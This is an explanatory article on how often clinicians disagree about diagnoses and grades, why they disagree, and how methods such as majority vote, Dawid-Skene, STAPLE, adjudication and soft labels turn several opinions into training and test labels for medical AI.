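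The company then raised the daily target in steps from 150 patients to about 300, and the annotator's pay fell by more than half. Even if every patient had been new, 300 records would have taken 10 to 15 hours. The annotator described running to the toilet to save time. The annotator had a medical education but had not yet passed the licensing exam, so "labelled by doctors" can cover a wide range of qualifications.

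The second interviewee had a master's degree in neurosurgery and earned 13,000 yuan a month, compared with about 5,000 in earlier jobs at community clinics. The job was scoring real conversations between users and a large internet company's health chatbot. Two people scored each conversation, argued until they agreed, and passed the result to a team leader. The leader sent work back if it contained too many full marks, so the scorers looked for faults in answers they considered good. This would have biased the scores downwards even when the two scorers agreed.

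The third was a dermatologist with more than 20 years' experience who worked part-time for an hourly fee, naming possible diagnoses from a single photograph. At first the project had no common standard, so some doctors wrote detailed diagnoses, others wrote a few words, and they used different names for the same disease. The company didn't pay for the time doctors spent reconciling their answers, so two or three hours of work often earned one hour's pay. The dermatologist quit after two weeks.

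Three months later the company invited the dermatologist back. It had a new manager and now trained its annotators together, which made the work faster. But during training the company also told them not to suggest very uncommon diagnoses. The dermatologist suspected this was to save money, because a rare diagnosis was likely to differ from the other doctors' answers and someone would have to spend time defending it. A model trained on those labels would have few examples of rare skin diseases to learn from, even though the company had hired an experienced specialist who could recognise them. The dermatologist turned down the offer.

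## How often do clinicians disagree about the same case, and why?

Clinicians usually agree when a case is clear but often disagree when it lies near the border between two diagnoses. Breast biopsies are a good example. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015), 115 American pathologists each diagnosed 60 biopsies from a set of 240, using one slide per patient. Three specialists had already examined the slides separately and then met to agree on a reference diagnosis for each.

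The diagnoses fell into four categories. Benign tissue needs little or no follow-up. Atypia is abnormal growth that is not cancer but raises the risk of it. Ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) is cancer-like cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts, and invasive cancer has spread into the surrounding tissue. Of the pathologists' 6,900 diagnoses, 75.3% matched the reference. At least nine months later, 49 pathologists read their slides again, which showed how often they repeated their earlier diagnoses.

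| Diagnosis | Matched the specialists' reference | Two pathologists agreed with each other | One pathologist gave the same answer twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 87% | 77% | 84% |
| Atypia | 48% | 43% | 53% |
| DCIS | 84% | 79% | 84% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 89% | 92% |

Atypia falls between benign tissue and DCIS in severity, and pathologists erred in both directions. Of the 27 who read one slide that the specialists had labelled as atypia, 9 called it benign, 13 called it atypia and 5 called it DCIS. Depending on the pathologist, the patient might have had no treatment, closer monitoring or surgery.

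The overall figure of 75.3% understates agreement in everyday practice because Elmore and colleagues deliberately included many cases of atypia and DCIS. With the mix of biopsies seen in American women in their fifties, about 92% of all diagnoses would match the reference, but only about 38% of atypia diagnoses would. Benign biopsies are so much more common than atypia that the small share wrongly called atypia outnumbers the real cases.

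The specialists didn't always agree either. Before their meetings, all three gave the same diagnosis for only 180 of the 240 biopsies. Elmore and colleagues point out that nobody has shown that the specialists' diagnoses predict what happens to patients any better than the other pathologists' do.

### Agreement in other specialties

Agreement is somewhat better in prostate cancer grading. The review *Low‐risk prostate lesions* cites a comparison of 23 specialist pathologists in which kappa between pairs ranged from 0.60 to 0.73. In another comparison, 85 pathologists and trainees gave a lower grade than an expert panel in 22.5% of readings and a higher grade in only 7.0%. Because most of these errors are in the same direction, combining several opinions won't cancel them out.

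Finding a small abnormality in a large scan is harder than grading one that somebody has already found. LIDC-IDRI is a widely used public collection of 1,018 chest CT scans, which Armato and colleagues described in 2011. Four radiologists searched each scan for nodules, small rounded growths that may be early lung cancer. Each first worked alone, then reviewed their own marks after seeing those of the other three, but they did not have to agree. Of the 2,669 growths that at least one radiologist marked as a nodule of 3 mm or more, all four marked only 928 (35%) as such.

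This figure excludes the healthy lung that all four radiologists left unmarked, so it is lower than an overall percentage of agreement would be. Some of the disagreement was about size, because a radiologist could see a growth but judge it smaller than 3 mm. Even so, a developer who accepted any one radiologist's mark would have nearly three times as many nodules to train on as one who required all four.

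Psychiatrists have no scan or tissue sample to settle most diagnoses. In field trials of DSM-5, the American manual of mental disorders, two clinicians separately interviewed the same patient. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that kappa was at least 0.60 for some of the 23 diagnoses and below 0.20 for others. For major depression it was 0.28, even though the clinicians had written criteria.

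Sylolypavan and colleagues add that the psychiatrists agreed on major depression only 4% to 15% of the time. That range may be the share of all patients whom both psychiatrists diagnosed with depression. It can't be the ordinary percentage of matching answers, because a kappa of 0.28 requires two people to match on at least 28% of cases, even if chance agreement is zero.

Recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEGs) can be just as difficult to interpret. Sylolypavan and colleagues cite an average kappa of 0.38 among experts who looked for periodic discharges (sharp waves that repeat at fairly regular intervals) in the EEGs of intensive-care patients.

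Doctors agreed even less about how urgently patients needed to be seen. In *Human- Versus Machine Learning–Based Triage Using Digitalized Patient Histories in Primary Care* (Entezarjou, Edstedt Bonamy and colleagues, 2020), five Swedish doctors read about 300 questionnaires that patients had filled in about complaints such as coughs, rashes and headaches, and decided whether each patient needed an urgent physical examination. Their average kappa was 0.20. The panel included one intern and two specialists, but the intern agreed with the others as well as anyone did.

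These results show that low agreement also occurs among experienced annotators and in carefully run projects. They can't be used to rank specialties, because the tasks and the mix of cases differed.

### When clinicians contradict themselves

The pathologists who reread their slides agreed with their own earlier answers only 53% of the time for atypia, compared with 43% agreement between two different pathologists. Much of the disagreement about atypia therefore doesn't come from lasting differences between pathologists.

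In the Swedish project, a doctor with more than ten years' experience, who was not on the panel of five, reassessed 50 questionnaires. The doctor's new decisions matched the earlier ones 78% of the time, with a kappa of 0.55. Entezarjou and colleagues had trained a model on this doctor's decisions, so some of the training labels would have been different if the doctor had labelled the questionnaires on another day.

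Clinicians can be much more consistent with themselves when the task has a more definite rule. PD-L1 is a protein on some tumour cells, and the percentage of cells that carry it helps doctors decide whether to give immunotherapy. In *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, pathologists on an international course assessed the same 15 samples on two days. They gave the same answer both times in 95.9% of cases when deciding whether at least 1% of cells were positive, and in 91.4% when the cut-off was 50%.

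At the higher cut-off, 171 results changed from negative to positive and 207 from positive to negative. This suggests mostly random variation rather than a general shift in standards. The pathologists were in the middle of training and had little time to forget the samples, so their agreement may have been higher than in routine work.

### Missing information, different definitions and slips

Two clinicians may disagree because neither has enough information and each fills the gap differently. The breast pathologists had one slide, the patient's age and the type of biopsy. In practice they could have looked at more slides, ordered other stains or consulted a colleague. They said they would have wanted a second opinion in 36% of their readings. They matched the reference in 63% of those readings and 82% of the rest. They could partly tell when the evidence was too weak for a confident answer,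 but a label that records only the diagnosis leaves this out.

Clinicians can also see the same thing and name it differently. Elmore and colleagues did not give the pathologists standard definitions because they wanted to observe ordinary practice. A pathologist with a broader definition of atypia would repeatedly disagree with a colleague, even if both saw the same cells.

The problem grows when developers combine data from several sources. *Hurdles to Artificial Intelligence Deployment* (Abdalla and Fine, 2023) compared the lists of chest X-ray labels in two public data sets and a commercial product. The lists overlapped by less than half. Some mixed visible findings, such as consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material), with diseases that can cause them, such as pneumonia. One radiologist may label a white patch "consolidation" and another "pneumonia". A program that compares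 the labels would count this as a disagreement, although the two radiologists might treat the patient the same way.

Definitions matter even when annotators work from text. Sylolypavan and colleagues cite a project in which clinically trained annotators read chest X-ray reports and decided whether each described pneumonia. Their agreement was hardly better than chance (kappa 0.085). The annotators must have differed over what a report needed to contain to count as pneumonia, since they weren't interpreting the X-rays themselves.

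A slip is an error that the clinician would recognise once somebody pointed it out. One of the biopsies in the breast test was mostly DCIS but had a tiny area of invasive cancer. Two of the three specialists missed it when they worked alone, but the third saw it and the panel confirmed it in discussion. Having another reader helped, but clearer definitions wouldn't have, because the two specialists knew what invasive cancer looked like.

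### Skill and readiness to diagnose

Clinicians differ in how well they tell disease from health and in how readily they diagnose disease when they are unsure. These differences are easy to confuse because either can lead one radiologist to report far more pneumonia than another. In the invented example below, three radiologists each read X-rays from 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have pneumonia.

| | Cautious, skilled | Ready to diagnose, equally skilled | Less skilled |
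|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia found | 80 | 90 | 70 |
| Pneumonia missed | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Healthy patients wrongly diagnosed | 45 | 103 | 130 |
| Total diagnoses | 125 | 193 | 200 |

The first two radiologists distinguish pneumonia from other shadows equally well, but the second diagnoses it on weaker evidence and so finds ten more cases and raises 58 more false alarms. The less skilled radiologist makes about as many diagnoses as the second but misses three times as many cases, so a hospital could not distinguish these two by their total number of diagnoses alone.

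*Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2022) separates differences in radiologists' skill from differences in how readily they diagnose pneumonia, using chest X-rays from American hospitals for military veterans. At a given hospital and time, which radiologist reads a patient's X-ray is close to random, so over many patients, about the same share of each radiologist's patients should have pneumonia. The researchers compared how often each radiologist diagnosed pneumonia. They also counted patients whom the radiologist had cleared but another doctor diagnosed with pneumonia within days, and treated these as likely misses.

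Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also tended to miss more cases of it. If they had differed only in how readily they diagnosed it, those who diagnosed more would have missed fewer cases, so they must have differed in skill too. Chan and colleagues estimated that skill accounted for 39% of the variation in how often radiologists diagnosed pneumonia.

Their model also suggests why less skilled radiologists diagnose pneumonia more often. Most radiologists regard a missed pneumonia as worse than a false alarm, so one who often can't tell whether a patient has pneumonia will reasonably diagnose it in more of the doubtful cases. Telling that radiologist to diagnose pneumonia only as often as the average radiologist would reduce false alarms but cause more misses, while better training would reduce both.

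The method can miscount missed cases, because some patients develop pneumonia after a correctly negative X-ray and others recover from a missed pneumonia without anyone discovering it. The researchers adjusted for this in their model, but the estimate of 39% depends on those adjustments. The finding that radiologists who diagnosed more cases also missed more depends mainly on the random assignment of patients.

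The breast pathologists showed a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Those who saw at least 20 breast cases a week matched the reference 80% of the time, compared with 72% for those who saw fewer than five. They were less likely to overstate or understate the severity of a case, though only the difference in understatement was statistically clear. A greater readiness to diagnose disease would have increased overstatement and reduced understatement.

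How readily clinicians make a judgement still matters when there is no right answer to measure their skill against. For instance, the models trained on the Glasgow intensive-care consultants' scores differed in how readily they classified patients as fit to leave.

### Three kinds of noise

*Noise* (2021), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, offers another way to divide up disagreement. They define noise as unwanted variation between judgements that ought to be the same. This differs from label noise because if every doctor makes the same mistake, there is a lot of label noise but no noise in Kahneman's sense.

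Suppose several doctors grade the same set of chatbot replies:

- Level noise is a difference in overall strictness. One doctor passes 85% of the replies and another passes 65%.
- Pattern noise is a difference in how doctors respond to particular cases. Two doctors both pass 75%, but one is strict about drug doses and the other about unclear advice, so they fail different replies.
- Occasion noise is variation within one doctor. A doctor passes a reply in the morning and fails the same reply when tired in the evening.

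A project can correct level noise by adjusting for each doctor's strictness. Reducing pattern noise requires clearer rules about the features doctors disagree on, or opinions from several doctors. More opinions also reduce occasion noise, even if they come from the same doctor on different days. Researchers can distinguish pattern noise from occasion noise only if at least some doctors judge the same case twice.

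### Disagreement over chatbot replies

Borgohain and Mariathas applied this scheme to OpenAI's HealthBench, using 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether a chatbot's reply met a criterion. They counted each pairing of a reply and a criterion as one case, which gave 29,511 cases. The physicians found the criterion met in 77% of judgements and disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

The researchers scored "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0, then calculated how much of the variance in these scores came from each source.

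| Source | Share of variance | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% | Some physicians are more lenient overall |
| Criterion | 15.8% | Some criteria are easier to meet |
| Residual | 81.8% | Everything else |

The physician's share corresponds to level noise. Though small, it is equivalent to a standard deviation of about 6.6 percentage points. If the average physician marks 76% of cases as met, about two-thirds of physicians would fall between 69% and 82%. That difference could easily affect a comparison between two chatbots if different physicians graded each one. But it explains little of the disagreement within individual cases. Removing the judgements of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

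Borgohain and Mariathas's residual includes differences between replies, because their calculation accounted for the physician and the criterion but not the individual reply. They therefore go too far in interpreting the whole residual as pattern noise plus occasion noise. Suppose one reply tells a user with chest pain to call an ambulance and another doesn't. If two physicians both mark the first "met" and the second "not met", they agree completely, but the difference between the replies still adds to the residual.

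Their other figures allow a rough correction. For yes-or-no labels, the variance among judgements of the same case is half the probability that two physicians differ. Pairs of physicians differed about 22% of the time, so this variance is 0.11, or about 61% of the total variance of 0.18. Subtracting the 2.4% for overall leniency leaves about 58% for pattern and occasion noise. The remaining 23 points or so of the residual come from differences between replies that the physicians agreed about.

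The corrected figure of 58% is a share of the variation, not the percentage of labels that are wrong or how often doctors disagree. It also can't show how much of the variation is occasion noise, because no physician judged the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that occasion noise could account for 20% to 40% of the residual, based on the pathologists who contradicted themselves about atypia. But atypia was by far the hardest category in that test, and for the other three the pathologists repeated their answers at least 84% of the time.

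Borgohain and Mariathas found few features that predicted disagreement. Medical specialty made little difference. Criteria that called for a value judgement, such as whether a reply was appropriate, produced slightly more disagreement than factual ones. A model that used simple features such as the length of the reply could barely predict which cases physicians would dispute. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that the limit on agreement is "largely structural", but disagreement that these features don't explain may still be avoidable. A physician might be able to explain in one sentence why a reply was borderline, even if its length and subject didn't predict the disagreement.

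The strongest clue was missing information. In a separate exercise, physicians had sorted some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Borgohain and Mariathas compared disagreement across 8,526 cases from these conversations:

| Type of conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only true medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% |
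| Missing context or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or unclear wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55. Medical ambiguity that would remain even with all the obtainable facts had no detectable effect. The physicians were judging whether a chatbot's reply met a criterion, not choosing a treatment, so two who would treat a patient differently could still agree that the reply admitted the evidence was uncertain.

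The comparison doesn't prove that missing information caused the extra disagreement. Physicians graded different conversations against different criteria, and disagreement was highest, at 30.0%, in the part of HealthBench that tests whether a chatbot asks for more context. The criteria there may be harder to apply. Borgohain and Mariathas don't report adjusting for this.

### What better instructions could remove

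Philipp and colleagues' German study found higher agreement than HealthBench. All ten physicians graded the answers to the same 200 questions, without discussing them or practising together. The average pair agreed on 84.1% of answers, with a kappa of 0.612. The HealthBench figures give a kappa of about 0.36, assuming that two physicians graded every case and each marked 77% of cases as met.

The German task was easier to grade consistently. Each answer only had to fill one gap in an exam-style sentence, and the physicians could see a model answer. HealthBench replies can run to several paragraphs and may only partly meet a criterion. Philipp and colleagues also left out any pair in which one physician had abstained, which probably removed some of the most doubtful cases. Eight of the ten physicians worked in neurology departments, so a more varied panel might have agreed less.

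The German instructions gave physicians written definitions and worked examples for judging correctness. If the question asked which vitamin is important for blood clotting, "vitamin K" was correct, but "fat-soluble vitamins" was too general and therefore incorrect. For difficulty, the instructions told physicians to rely on their own impression. The same physicians rated the same questions on both measures, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.598 for correctness and 0.208 for difficulty. The instructions can't explain the whole gap, because difficulty is naturally more subjective and the two calculations weighted disagreements differently. But a rule about vague answers does settle a question that physicians would otherwise have to decide for themselves.

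Tests in breast pathology suggest that shared criteria reduce disagreement but don't eliminate it. Five pathologists agreed more on early breast lesions after they received training and standard criteria. In another test, six pathologists studied written criteria and example slides before classifying 24 abnormal growths, and all six agreed on only 14.

Instructions are most likely to reduce disagreement about names, categories and how to handle incomplete evidence. For example, they could require radiologists to label "consolidation" separately from "pneumonia", or specify whether a 3 mm growth counts as a nodule. Some annotators are also readier than others to mark a disease as present, and instructions can reduce this difference by specifying how sure an annotator must be. They help less with differences in skill, because skill takes practice and feedback, and they can't prevent every accidental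 error.

Where information is missing, the solution is instead to supply it. If disagreement in the HealthBench conversations with missing context or unclear wording fell to the level of those with no uncertainty, the overall rate in that group of 8,526 cases would drop from about 19% to 13%. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the missing information caused all of the extra disagreement. Supplying the information would also defeat the purpose of some conversations, which leave out facts to test whether the chatbot asks for them. For those, the instructions would have to specify which questions a good reply should include.

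Some borderline cases remain unresolved even after senior review. In *DDx-TRACE* (2026), a test of how AI models investigate brain and spine disorders, physicians labelled each scan as essential, optional or unnecessary for the diagnosis. They also ranked the scans and rated how rare each case was. Most disagreements were between neighbouring answers, such as "essential" and "optional". Senior physicians reviewed the disagreements, but 20 of the 211 cases still had contradictory labels. The developers left those cases out of their experiments, so the models' scores don't show how well they handle cases on which the experts still disagreed.

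## How are several opinions turned into one label?

When several clinicians label the same case, researchers usually have to combine their answers before they can train or test a model. They can count votes, give more weight to better annotators, or ask the annotators to discuss the case. Some projects keep every opinion instead. Voting and weighting work much better when annotators make different mistakes than when they all make the same ones.

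### Majority vote

Suppose three readers each label 85% of films correctly and make their mistakes independently. All three are right on 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 of the films, or 61.4%. Exactly two are right on 3 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.15, or 32.5%, because any one of the three could be the reader who errs. The majority is therefore right on 93.9% of films. With five such readers, it would be right on 97.3%.

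But some films mislead every reader. Suppose three readers, each right on 85% of films overall, all get the same 10% wrong and err independently on the rest. Each then labels 94.4% of the remaining films correctly, and the majority is right on 99.1% of them, but on only 89.2% of all films. The majority's gain over a single reader is 4.2 percentage points, compared with 8.9 when all errors are independent. Adding more readers who get the same 10% wrong could not raise accuracy above 90%.

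Real readers share some kinds of error more than others. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, had three American ophthalmologists separately grade photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the eye's blood vessels. The researchers compared these grades with the consensus of three retina specialists on 1,813 photographs. For moderate or worse disease, the figures were:

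| | Individual ophthalmologists | Majority, if errors were independent | Actual majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 74.9–76.4% | 84.9% | 83.8% |
| Specificity | 97.5–99.1% | 99.9% | 98.1% |

The middle column is calculated from the individual figures. The ophthalmologists missed disease almost independently, so voting recovered many of the missed cases. Their false alarms overlapped much more. The majority overstated the disease in 31 photographs, whereas independent false alarms would have led it to do so in one or two. The specialists had graded 20 of those 31 as mild, so in most of them the ophthalmologists had seen real disease but graded it as moderate or worse. Voting does little to correct this difference from the specialists if most readers draw the line between mild and moderate in the same place.

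### Giving better readers more weight

A majority vote also gives every reader equal weight. If a project knows how accurate its readers are, it can instead weight each vote by the reader's log-odds of being right, the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. A reader who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. A reader who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, so two such readers together get 1.69. If both disagree with the stronger reader on a yes-or-no label, the stronger reader's answer becomes the label. With a difference in weight of 1.25, that answer has about a 78% chance of being right if the readers err independently and both answers were equally likely to begin with.

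*Optimizing Resources for On-the-Fly Label Estimation with Multiple Unknown Medical Experts* (Bary, Godelaine and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this rule to decide whether a case needs another doctor's opinion. But a project rarely knows its readers' accuracy, because measuring it requires the correct answers the readers were supposed to provide.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to estimate both together:

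1. Guess the label for every case, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and calculate each reader's error rates, such as how often the reader misses disease and how often the reader raises a false alarm.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability of each possible label for every case, with more weight for the more accurate readers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, now using the probabilities instead of the first guesses, until the figures stop changing.

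Suppose the 95% reader and the two 70% readers label 1,000 films, half of which show disease, and each reader is equally accurate on diseased and healthy films. If they err independently, all three should agree on about 470 films. The strong reader should be outvoted on 110, and each weaker reader on 210. A majority vote would be right on only 889 films, fewer than the strong reader alone. The Dawid-Skene method starts from that vote, but gradually corrects it:

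| Round | Estimated accuracy of strong reader | Estimated accuracy of each weaker reader | Chance that the strong reader is right when outvoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.0% | 79.0% | 36% |
| 2 | 88.0% | 74.6% | 46% |
| 3 | 88.3% | 73.2% | 50% |
| Final | 95% | 70% | 78% |

The method can identify the strong reader because the weaker readers each agree with the strong one on 680 films but with each other on only 580. In this example the final label is always the strong reader's answer. The other two readers affect only the confidence in it, which is 99% when all three agree.

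Shared errors can reverse this result. If the two weaker readers made identical mistakes, perhaps because the same teacher trained them, they would agree on every film. The method would then rate both as perfect and the strong reader as right only 68% of the time. A project that uses this method therefore needs readers with different backgrounds, or at least some cases with known answers to check the estimates against.

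The method also assumes that a reader's error rates are the same for every case with the same true answer. A reader who recognises nearly every obvious melanoma but few subtle ones gets a single error rate for both. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026), which uses this kind of model to simulate dermatologists, acknowledges that the model ignores that some images are more ambiguous than others.

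### Combining masks

A mask is a yes-or-no label for every pixel, so annotators' masks can be merged in similar ways. *A Survey on Deep Learning for Skin Lesion Segmentation* lists three simple ones: keep every pixel that anyone included, keep only those that everyone included, or take a majority vote on each pixel.

 

*A Survey on Deep Learning for Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2022) also describes a more elaborate method, STAPLE (Simultaneous Truth and Performance Level Estimation), which Warfield, Zou and Wells published in 2004. STAPLE is the Dawid-Skene method's counterpart for masks. *Quantification of LV function and mass by cardiovascular magnetic resonance*, which compares how different centres outline the heart, sets out the steps. The software first estimates the true mask. It then calculates each annotator's sensitivity (the share of pixels inside the estimated mask that the annotator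 included) and specificity (the share of pixels outside it that the annotator left out). It uses these figures to re-estimate the mask, and repeats both steps until the result settles.

Suppose a generous annotator marks 98% of a tumour but also 10% of the tissue around it, while a cautious annotator marks 80% of the tumour and only 1% of the surrounding tissue. If the generous annotator includes a pixel, the odds that it belongs to the tumour rise 9.8-fold (0.98/0.10), compared with 80-fold (0.80/0.01) if the cautious annotator includes it. If the generous annotator leaves a pixel out, the odds fall 45-fold, compared with about 5-fold for the cautious annotator. A pixel-by-pixel vote would ignore these differences.

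STAPLE produces a probability for each pixel, so the project has to choose a cut-off. *Large scale crowdsourced radiotherapy segmentations across a variety of cancer anatomic sites* used a cut-off of 0.95 to make separate consensus masks for experts and non-experts. A cut-off of 0.5 could have produced larger masks from the same outlines. Cropping the image differently can also change the mask, because specificity rises when the image contains more background that every annotator correctly leaves out.

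If every annotator stops short of a tumour's faint edge, the combined mask will too. *Investigation of Bias in Continuous Medical Image Label Fusion* (Xing, Prince and Landman, 2016) found a related problem in a version of STAPLE for continuous measurements, where the annotators' bias could not be determined from the labels alone. For example, if several annotators give similar lengths for a structure, the lengths may all be correct or all be 2 mm too long, and the data fit both explanations equally well.

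### Settling disagreements by discussion

Discussion lets one reader point out a lesion that the other two missed and that a vote would have discarded. Krause and colleagues used discussion to produce the reference standard for their retinal photographs. Three retina specialists first graded every photograph alone, on a five-point scale from no retinopathy through mild, moderate and severe to proliferative, the most advanced stage. They then reviewed every photograph they had disagreed on, partly in their own time and partly in live meetings, until all three accepted one grade.

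The discussions changed 113 of the 1,813 labels that a majority vote on the specialists' first grades would have produced, raising 97 and lowering 16. The largest change was in mild disease, whose main sign is microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels that are easy to overlook. The specialists graded 125 photographs as mild after discussion, but a majority vote would have labelled 62 of these as mild and 58 as healthy. It would also have put 25 of the 210 photographs that they eventually graded as moderate or worse below moderate.

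The discussions also showed that the specialists had been using different rules. When looking for signs of macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, some had counted fatty deposits over a wider area than the protocol specified. In many photographs, they also disagreed because marks from dust or the camera lens looked like small lesions. Agreeing on more precise definitions settled many of the remaining disputes. All three specialists said they had been more precise than in everyday practice, so the labels may be stricter than a diagnosis made in a clinic.

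The study had no independent test to confirm the new grades. Most of the changes were probably corrections, because a specialist who has seen a microaneurysm can show it to the others. But a specialist could also have persuaded two colleagues to accept a wrong grade, and the data can't show how often that happened.

Krause and colleagues concluded that a small set of adjudicated labels had substantially improved their model. They trained it on about 1.67 million photographs with ordinary grades, and used 3,737 adjudicated photographs to choose settings such as the image resolution. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. For moderate or worse disease, the results were:

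| Model | AUC against majority vote | AUC against adjudicated labels |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Earlier model with sharper images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| New model | 0.986 | 0.986 |

These results don't show how much of the improvement came from adjudication. The new model also had more training data, sharper images and a newer design, and the researchers did not build a comparison version using only unadjudicated labels.

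There is stronger evidence that adjudication changed what the researchers could measure. For mild or worse disease, higher-resolution images raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 against the adjudicated labels, but appeared to help only slightly when the majority vote was the reference. A microaneurysm may fill one pixel or less in the lower-resolution images and about seven in the higher-resolution ones. The majority vote had missed many microaneurysms, so some of the model's correct detections would have been counted as errors.

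### What consensus hides

Once a project settles on one label for a case, a case that divided the readers looks the same in the data as one on which they all agreed. This makes test scores harder to interpret. If experts are evenly split on a yes-or-no question, another expert has a 50% chance of matching the recorded answer, the same as a coin toss. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues more generally that when the reference answers are very uncertain, an expert may score no better than a random labeller.

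Some projects remove disputed cases. Mihai and Groza (2025), in *Explainable Fundus Image Curation and Lesion Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy*, propose a procedure for outlines of lesions on retinal photographs. The project discards a clinician's outlines for an image if they differ too much from those of several others, and discards the image itself if the remaining clinicians still agree too little. This removes careless work, but it could also remove the outlines of the only clinician who noticed a faint lesion. The retina specialists' discussions show that such lone findings can be worth keeping.

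Leaving out disputed cases also tends to raise a model's score, although a hospital that uses the model can't leave out its difficult patients. Gündel, Ghesu and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-task Learning for Chest X-ray Abnormality Classification on Noisy Labels*, tested a model on 12 abnormalities and reported an average AUC of 0.883. On a smaller set of films with high-confidence labels from three radiologists, the average was 0.945. Some of the increase probably came from better labels and some from easier films, but the two averages don't show how much came from each.

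### Keeping every opinion

The simplest way to preserve disagreement is to record proportions. If two of three readers see a pneumothorax, the label becomes 0.67 instead of "yes", and a model can learn to give a similar probability. When readers rank possible diagnoses, a project can count each reader's first choice as 1, second as 1/2 and third as 1/3, add up the scores for each diagnosis, and scale the totals to sum to 1.

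*Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to photographs of 419 skin conditions. In one case, six dermatologists each listed the diagnoses they considered possible. Five included melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, but only one ranked it alone in first place. Four included haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, and two ranked it alone in first place. A vote on first choices would label the case haemangioma and lose the warning that it might be cancer.

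Proportions based on six opinions are uncertain, because six other dermatologists might have given different lists. Stutz and colleagues therefore calculated 1,000 sets of probabilities compatible with the dermatologists' lists. Haemangioma was the most likely diagnosis in some sets and melanoma in others. A model's score was the share of sets in which the most likely diagnosis was among the model's three suggestions.

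One model suggested haemangioma and two types of mole, but not melanoma. Another suggested haemangioma, one type of mole and melanoma. If the only accepted label were haemangioma, both would get full marks. Under the two statistical methods the researchers tried, the model that left out melanoma scored 0.70 and 0.52, while the other scored 1.00 and 0.99.

The leading diagnosis was substantially uncertain in at least a quarter of the test cases. A model's accuracy could vary by up to 4% depending on which plausible set of probabilities the researchers used, which is enough to change which of two similar models looks better.

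The researchers also asked two dermatologists to review some of the most uncertain cases, who attributed most of the disagreement to inconclusive images or missing information and only a little to annotators' mistakes. This informal review suggests that showing the same photographs to more dermatologists would not have settled many of these cases.

The method is more complicated because its users have to decide how far to trust the annotators. Stutz and colleagues found no clearly correct setting, so they reported results for a range of settings. The method also treats the dermatologists' opinions as independent, so it can't detect a mistake that all six share.

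Keeping the individual opinions also matters when a model estimates its own uncertainty. Some systems give a set of possible diagnoses meant to include the correct one in a chosen percentage of cases. Stutz and others (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, used voted labels for skin conditions to adjust such a system to reach 72%. When they checked it against the experts' individual annotations, it fell short by 10% on average, because the voted labels had made the cases look more certain than the experts had found them.

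A project that keeps every opinion should also record who gave it. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) used a public collection with diagnoses from three dermatologists per case. To compare models with individual dermatologists, the researchers had to reconstruct each dermatologist's list of diagnoses from the published labels. They started with 318 suitable cases but could use only 78, and the dermatologists had been less confident about those than about the rest.

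### Eleven consultants and eleven models

The Glasgow intensive-care study shows how the choice of expert can affect a model. Sylolypavan and colleagues had 11 models, each trained on a different consultant's severity scores (A to E) for the same 60 cases. They tested the models on 2,600 records from a hospital in Bern, Switzerland. Half the records came from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the last hour before a patient died there.

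Kappa between pairs of models averaged only 0.255 and ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. Agreement was lower for patients who left alive (Fleiss' kappa 0.174) than for those who died (0.267). A hospital's model could therefore give quite different advice depending on which consultant's scores it was trained on, especially about who was ready to leave.

One option is to use only the best consultant's labels. The researchers could not compare the consultants by seniority because the data were anonymous, so they measured how "learnable" each consultant's labels were by training a model on some of them and testing how well it predicted the rest. The learnability scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.77. They correlated only moderately with performance on the Bern patients (0.51), and in one later analysis the correlation was −0.51.

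Sylolypavan and colleagues concluded that there may be no "super expert" in intensive care. The evidence for this is weak, because how well a model can learn a consultant's judgments is a poor measure of the consultant's expertise. An excellent consultant may reason in a way that a model can't learn from 60 examples.

They then compared two ways of combining the labels. A model trained on the majority vote of all 11 consultants scored 0.254 on the Bern patients. A model trained on the majority vote of only the most learnable label sets, those scoring above 0.7, scored 0.438 and beat almost all the models trained on a single consultant's labels. The researchers recommend checking whether a model can learn each expert's labels before combining them.

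However, the test favoured models that used the ends of the scale. Only A counted as correct for a patient who left alive, and only E for one who died, so B, C and D were always wrong. A model that answered A for everyone would have been right for half the patients, a higher share than either combined model achieved. The two consultants whose models most readily classified patients as fit to leave were both among the three with the most learnable labels. Selecting for learnability may have picked out consultants who used A freely rather than those with better judgement.

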